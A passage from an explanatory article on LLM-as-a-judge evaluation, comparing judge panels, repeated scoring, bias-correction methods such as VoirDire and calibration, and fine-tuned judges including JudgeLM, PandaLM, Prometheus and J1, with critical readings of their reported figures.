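| GPT-4-turbo | 61.5% | 80.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54.7% | 68.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.7% | 38.9% | 20.6% |
| Panel with Llama | 57.7% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
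| Panel with Qwen | 58.2% | 71.0% | 64.7% |

Replacing Llama with Qwen in the panel raised position consistency from 32.3% to 71.0% and left human agreement almost unchanged. GPT-4-turbo alone beat both panels on both measures, so adding the weaker judges made the results worse.

The panel with Llama was less consistent than any of its members, which is strange. Perhaps the two GPT models often disagreed, which left Llama with the deciding vote, but Gu and colleagues don't explain the result.

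The bias tests are weaker evidence. Each had between 24 and 34 items, so one item moves a score by 3 to 4 points. The panel that included Qwen also has the same scores as Qwen2.5-7B alone on all six tests, to two decimal places. A majority vote that included GPT-4-turbo would be very unlikely to produce that, so the figures may be a copying error and shouldn't count as evidence that the panel reduced those biases.

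### Asking one judge several times

A cheaper alternative is to run the same judge repeatedly and pool its answers. Gu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-turbo, along with two other common fixes:

| Method with GPT-3.5-turbo | Human agreement | Position consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 54.7% | 68.8% |
| Majority of five verdicts | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Mean of five scores | 54.7% | 69.6% |
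| Best of five scores | 52.0% | 58.7% |
| Verdict with an explanation | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| Asking the judge to check its verdict | 54.9% | 69.3% |

Majority voting raised consistency by 1.3 points and did not improve agreement, which is too little to support Gu and colleagues' claim that it has clear benefits. They ran the judge at temperature 0, which leaves little randomness to average out. Self-checking had almost no effect, perhaps because the model was overconfident in its first verdict. Asking for explanations made the results worse, although Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to give evidence before its scores.

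For pairwise comparisons, they advise choosing a strong model, judging each pair in both orders and taking the majority over repeated runs. They also conclude that the common fixes are "not fully effective" at improving judges or reducing their biases. Their data give much stronger support for choosing a strong model than for repeating runs.

Repeating the same judge can help more when it scores answers one at a time and its scores vary. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested GPT-5.4 at temperature 1 on RewardBench 2, where the judge has to give the best of four answers the highest score. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Averaging three scores achieved most of that gain.

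Part of that gain comes from breaking ties, which counted as errors. The tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. If these were ties for first place, the share of outright wrong choices must have risen from 7.9% to 14.0%, which means that, on net, about 62% of the broken ties went to the right answer. This is a useful improvement, but a less dramatic one than the headline figure suggests.

A smaller model with a more specific prompt may be better value. GPT-5.4 mini also reached 81.5% with eight scores and one added sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in maths problems. That cost about a quarter as much as eight scores from the full model.

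Like swapping, however, repetition does nothing about a steady preference for long answers.

### When the whole panel shares a bias

Voting can't remove a bias that every judge on a panel shares, so such a panel has the same weakness as a single judge. On RewardBench, all nine of Kohli's judges favoured the answer labelled A, even though the prompt warned against position bias and the answers were in random order.

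Nor can the judges' scores reveal it. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove this for a simple model in which scores depend on both quality and an irrelevant feature, such as length. The same pattern of agreement could come from either, and no amount of further scoring will tell them apart. Their solution is to change the irrelevant feature deliberately. They reformat, shorten or reorder answers while trying to preserve what matters, have the same judges score both versions, and record which scores move. They then correct each item's scores:

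$$\tilde{x}=x-\alpha\frac{\bar{G}x}{\lambda_{\max}(\bar{G})}$$

Here $x$ is the list of the judges' scores, and $\bar{G}$ is a matrix that records how those scores moved together when edits changed only the surface. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, measures the strongest joint movement. The formula shrinks that component of the scores by a fraction $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and doesn't change components that didn't react. VoirDire also gives less weight to combinations of judges that react strongly to the edits.

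A plain majority vote among 20 open models of up to 14 billion parameters was right on only 51.7% of Chatbot Arena items, while VoirDire was right on 64.6%. VoirDire also beat the majority vote by 8.1 points on RewardBench 2 and by 2.4 points on MT-Bench. It needs no human labels for the edited pairs, but Shin and Sala used labelled data to choose the edits and tune the settings. It also works only for features that someone thought to test.

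### How many judges, and how many labels?

At the correlation Kohli found on MNLI, two judges are equivalent to 1.44 independent votes, three to 1.68, five to 1.95 and nine to 2.18. Adding more judges could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.56, so three to five judges provide most of the benefit.

Newer models have not changed this. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the test with 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same three tasks. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion, such as a 60–40 split, rather than only the majority view. On that measure, the 32 judges did as well as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people.

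Which judges a panel includes matters more than how many. The five or seven most accurate judges tend to fail on the same items. Replacing one or two of them with judges ranked 15th or lower raised panel accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points in all eight cases tested. The researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new data.

A plain majority vote needs no human labels. Measuring how much the judges' errors overlap takes about 200 to 300 labels, the point at which Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized. Learning how to weight the judges can take more, depending on the method.

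In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared two ways of combining verdicts from a pool of seven judges. Simple pooling either averages the verdicts or learns a few weights. The flexible method learns a separate prediction for every combination of verdicts, and seven judges with three possible verdicts each can produce 2,187 combinations. Simple pooling had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of those 16. The panels they selected with the flexible method averaged only about 1.5 to 4 judges, because each extra judge spread the labels more thinly across the combinations.

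The value of more labels varied by task. On LLMBar, increasing the labels for fitting from 20 to 300 cut the squared error of simple pooling from 0.229 to 0.186. With 20 labels, it was only slightly better than always predicting 50%, which would give an error of 0.25. On RewardBench, going from 50 to 800 labels reduced the error only from 0.024 to 0.023. Choosing judges and comparing methods took another 200 labels on LLMBar and 600 on RewardBench. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the labels to order the judges, half for fitting and a quarter for validation. They also suggest starting with one strong judge and a few simple pooling methods, and adding complexity only if it does better on the validation labels.

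Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, recommends keeping weak judges if there are enough labels to learn how reliable each one is. In Li's theoretical analysis, a judge with accuracy $p$ gets the weight

$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, which reverses its vote and makes it equally useful. Only a judge that is right exactly 50% of the time contributes nothing. These weights are optimal when the judges err independently, but the studies of effective votes show that they don't.

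Li's experiments used between 38 and 174 judges and half of each benchmark, about 175 to 1,490 pairs, as labelled data. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. Before calibration, dropping weak judges could improve raw accuracy. The calibrated results are almost too good, since the full panel's loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench, a benchmark meant to be hard, corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the right answer.

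The advice to keep every judge fits Zhu and colleagues' findings better than it appears. Li's method estimates one reliability figure per judge, so adding a judge barely increases the number of labels needed. Zhu and colleagues' panels were small because their method tried to learn every combination of verdicts.

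## Can a model be trained to judge without bias?

Swapping, calibration and panels all work on a judge's verdicts without changing the judge. A fine-tuned judge is a model given further training on examples of judgments. Developers usually collect questions with pairs of answers, get verdicts from people or a stronger model (the teacher), and train a smaller model to reproduce those verdicts. The resulting judge is cheap to run and doesn't change when a company updates its model. Developers can also use training to try to remove biases before anyone uses the judge.

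### JudgeLM and swap augmentation

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 questions from public datasets and answers from 11 open models. GPT-4 scored a random pair of answers to each question and explained its scores. The researchers used 100,000 of these examples to train versions of Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and kept 5,000 for testing. The GPT-4 labels cost about $4,000.

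Swap augmentation is meant to reduce position bias by adding a copy of each training example with the two answers and their scores exchanged. In one example, the question asks how many albums a band would have made if it had added two more to its existing two. One answer is "4" and the other breaks off mid-sentence.

| Training example | First answer | Second answer | Scores to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
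| Original | "4" | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" | 10 and 1 |
| Swapped copy | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" | "4" | 1 and 10 |

The explanation changes too, so praise for "Assistant 1" becomes praise for "Assistant 2". A judge trained on both versions can't get both right by favouring one position.

The first two rows below show the effect of swap augmentation on a small training set. The other rows show results with more data or a larger model, without the augmentation.

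| Judge and training data | Agreement with GPT-4 | Position consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 3,500 examples | 75.87% | 73.45% |
| 7B, 3,500 examples with swap augmentation | 76.51% | 78.89% |
| 7B, 10,000 examples | 78.89% | 78.25% |
| 7B, 100,000 examples | 83.71% | 82.62% |
| 33B, 3,500 examples | 85.38% | 85.16% |
| 33B, 100,000 examples | 90.06% | 87.93% |

Swap augmentation improved consistency about as much as nearly tripling the number of GPT-4 labels, and it needs no new labels. But it raised agreement with GPT-4 by only 0.6 points, while the extra labels raised it by 3.0. Model size mattered more than either, since the 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples beat the 7B judge trained on 100,000 on both consistency and agreement.

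JudgeLM has two other training methods. Reference support adds a correct answer to the prompt and has GPT-4 judge the pair again using it. In the 3,500-example test, this raised agreement to 80.15% and consistency to 81.23%, a larger gain than from swap augmentation. But a judge trained without references did worse when given one, and its consistency fell to 67.75%. Reference drop fixes this by randomly removing the reference from some training examples, so that the judge learns to work with or without one.

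The finished judges use all three methods and the full training set. When tested without references, they were about 1 to 3.4 points more consistent than judges trained on 100,000 examples without these methods, but their agreement with GPT-4 was about 1 to 2.6 points lower. The finished 33B judge was also more consistent than its teacher, GPT-4 (91.4% compared with 85.8%).

### Agreement with people

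JudgeLM reached over 90% agreement with GPT-4 on the same categories of question that it was trained on. That figure therefore isn't comparable to agreement between humans, which reached at most 82% on MT-Bench, although Zhu, Wang and Wang say that JudgeLM surpasses it.

A better test uses 999 pairs of answers that people labelled for PandaLM, an earlier fine-tuned judge. JudgeLM-33B matched the human label on 75.2% of them, the 13B version on 69.0% and the 7B version on 65.1%. GPT-4 scored 66.5%, so the largest JudgeLM apparently did better than the model whose judgments it was trained on.

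That GPT-4 score comes from *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which used swap-and-tie. The results include 330 ties for GPT-4 but only 105 for the human annotators, so at least 225 of GPT-4's 335 errors must be ties on pairs where people chose a winner. A judge that declared fewer ties could beat GPT-4 on this test without being any better at telling good answers from bad.

PandaLM also dealt with order before training, but by filtering rather than swap augmentation. GPT-3.5 labelled the training pairs, and the researchers removed those where its verdict changed with the order of the answers, leaving 300,000 examples. This probably removed many close pairs, where position bias does the most harm. The filtering didn't eliminate the bias. In JudgeLM's tests, PandaLM-7B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 74.8% of pairs.

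On the human-labelled pairs, PandaLM-7B scored 59.3%. The 70B version scored 66.9%, judging four more pairs correctly than GPT-4. Adding explanations and reference answers to the training data made a large difference, since a 7B version trained on verdicts alone scored 47.3%.

### Prometheus and custom rubrics

Single-answer scoring avoids the problem of answer order. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a 13B judge to score one answer from 1 to 5, using a reference answer and a user-supplied rubric. A user could ask, for example, whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss.

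The researchers wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20,000 instructions, five answers to each, with one meant to earn each score, and feedback on every answer. The training data contained 20,000 examples of each score, so the judge couldn't do well by favouring one number. The researchers also tried to keep answer length similar across scores, so that the judge wouldn't learn to associate length with quality.

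Prometheus's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897 on a set of 45 items, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. The set was too small to separate the two judges, and it left out coding and maths. GPT-4 was clearly ahead on larger sets of human preferences. In HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4 chose the preferred answer on 88.7% of pairs and Prometheus on 79.2%. Prometheus relies heavily on reference answers, and it had none in that test. When the researchers trained a 7B version without references, its correlation with the intended scores on new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.626.

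Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, added pairwise comparison. They trained one model to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then merged them. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of every parameter in the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{single}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pair}}$$

The final judges used a more elaborate version of this method. The larger one, based on Mixtral 8x7B, averaged 79.2% pairwise accuracy with merging, compared with 75.3% for a model trained on both tasks together. Merging two models trained on the same task didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from combining the tasks.

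The next table compares this judge with human raters. The first column gives the correlation with human scores on FLASK, a benchmark with 12 rubrics. The other columns give how often the judge agrees with humans about which of two responses is better. For MT-Bench and Auto-J Eval, these figures exclude pairs that humans rated as ties.

| Judge | FLASK | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
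| Mixtral 8x7B without judge training | 0.420 | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 85.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

Training helped on all four benchmarks, but on MT-Bench the gain was only about half a point.

### Do fine-tuned judges work on new tasks?

The main objection to fine-tuned judges is that they learn one kind of test instead of learning to judge in general. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) found that these judges did very well on test data similar to their training data but fell short of GPT-4 in several ways. The paper concluded that they can't replace GPT-4 in general, because there will always be tasks that their training didn't cover.

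Prometheus's own results support this. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the intended scores on a test set built like its training data, but only about 0.47 with GPT-4's scores on the Vicuna and MT-Bench questions. Kim, Suk and colleagues also acknowledge that training on one or two formats makes a judge less flexible. Prometheus 2 can score from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers, but someone who wants a ten-point scale or a checklist needs another judge.

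JudgeLM's developers reply that their judge does work on unfamiliar tasks. About 49% of PandaLM's human-labelled pairs belong to categories that don't appear in JudgeLM's data, such as business and summarizing. JudgeLM-33B also detected toxic messages about as well as GPT-4. When it checked answers to questions about images against a correct answer, it agreed with people 91.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 reached 95.6% after seeing seven examples in its prompt, so a general model can sometimes adapt without extra training.

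Newer tests are less favourable. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on human-labelled pairs before and after adding a potentially misleading feature, such as extra length, confident wording or a fake citation. It measures bias sensitivity as the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after this change.

| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs | Bias sensitivity |
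|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4% | 31.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.1% | 42.4% |
| Selene 1 Mini, 8B | 75.2% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no judge training | 71.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 71.8% | 26.9% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial cues. The results don't establish that, because JudgeLM and Prometheus 2 started from older models than the general-purpose judges they lost to. Comparing Selene with Llama 3.1 8B is fairer, because Selene is a fine-tuned version of that model. Selene was more accurate and less sensitive to bias. Judge training seems to have helped on many tasks but hurt on JudgeBench, a hard benchmark where Selene scored 24.9% and Llama 30.3%.

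A fine-tuned judge can also inherit its teacher's mistakes. If GPT-4 sometimes gives a wrong verdict at random, a student trained on thousands of its verdicts may average out the errors. But if GPT-4 consistently overrates a certain style, its labels train the student to do the same. Swap augmentation can make a student more consistent than its teacher because the correct verdict shouldn't change with the order of the answers, but it adds no information about which answer is better.

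### Rewarding consistent verdicts

One way to avoid copying a teacher's verdicts is to train on pairs in which one answer is worse by design. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 22,000 such pairs. For maths problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. For chat prompts, a model wrote the worse answer in response to a distorted version of the prompt.

They then trained Llama models with reinforcement learning. The judge reasons about each pair of answers several times and earns a reward of 1 each time it picks the better one. Training makes reasoning that earned an above-average reward more likely. In one version, the judge earns the reward only if it picks the better answer in both orders.

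The table shows results for the 8B judge on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with objectively correct answers, and on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. "Right" means the judge judged the pair correctly in both orders.

| Training | PPE, right | PPE, flips | JudgeBench, right | JudgeBench, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
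| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, reward for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

Training on both orders, which is much the same as swap augmentation, reduced flips on JudgeBench but not on PPE, so JudgeLM's result doesn't hold on every benchmark.

The consistency reward cut flips on PPE by about 8 points, but the judge's average accuracy across the two orders hardly changed (58.8% before and 58.3% after). On the pairs where it stopped flipping, the judge must therefore have settled on the wrong answer about as often as the right one. On JudgeBench, average accuracy rose by about a point, but the judge's accuracy still differed by 12 points between the two orders, which suggests that some position bias remained.

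Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, rewarding it when it gave the better answer a higher score. Answer order can't affect this judge, but it can give both answers the same score. On PPE, it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders on 43.9%. If a tie counts as half correct, the single-answer judge scores 58.5%, almost exactly the pairwise judge's accuracy averaged over both orders. On JudgeBench, it leads by about 3 points under the same rule.

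The gains carried over unevenly to benchmarks that J1 hadn't trained on. For the 70B judge trained on both orders, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on PPE Correctness, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Learning to spot wrong answers apparently did little to help the judge predict which of two answers people would prefer.

### Training against named biases

Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist 12 biases, including length, formatting, flattery and position. For the stylistic biases, GPT-4o wrote extra answers that contained subtle errors but had a feature that could mislead a judge, such as an attractive layout. GPT-4o then checked that the original good answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed this check. They first trained the judges on a small set of GPT-4o's explanations and then used reinforcement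 learning.

Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| Without bias examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| With bias examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% | 59.3% |

Adding the bias examples to training roughly halved bias sensitivity but slightly lowered accuracy on all four general benchmarks, including the two shown here. Using more bias examples tended to lower accuracy further without reducing sensitivity any more.

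After training on bias examples, the judge was more accurate on the biased pairs than on the originals, even though the added features were meant to mislead it. For the stylistic biases, those features always appeared in the worse answer, both in training and in the test, so the judge may have learned to penalize them instead of ignoring them. A judge that always marked down long or well-formatted answers would do well on this test but badly whenever the better answer was longer. Adding training pairs in which the better answer has the suspect feature would discourage this shortcut, and similar test pairs would reveal it.

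The test used different questions from the training data, and a different model rewrote the answers, so the judge wasn't simply recognising GPT-4o's style. But the test covered the same 12 biases, so it doesn't show whether the training would protect against others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger general model from 2025, did as well without this training, with a bias sensitivity of 10.2% and 83.9% accuracy on the original pairs.
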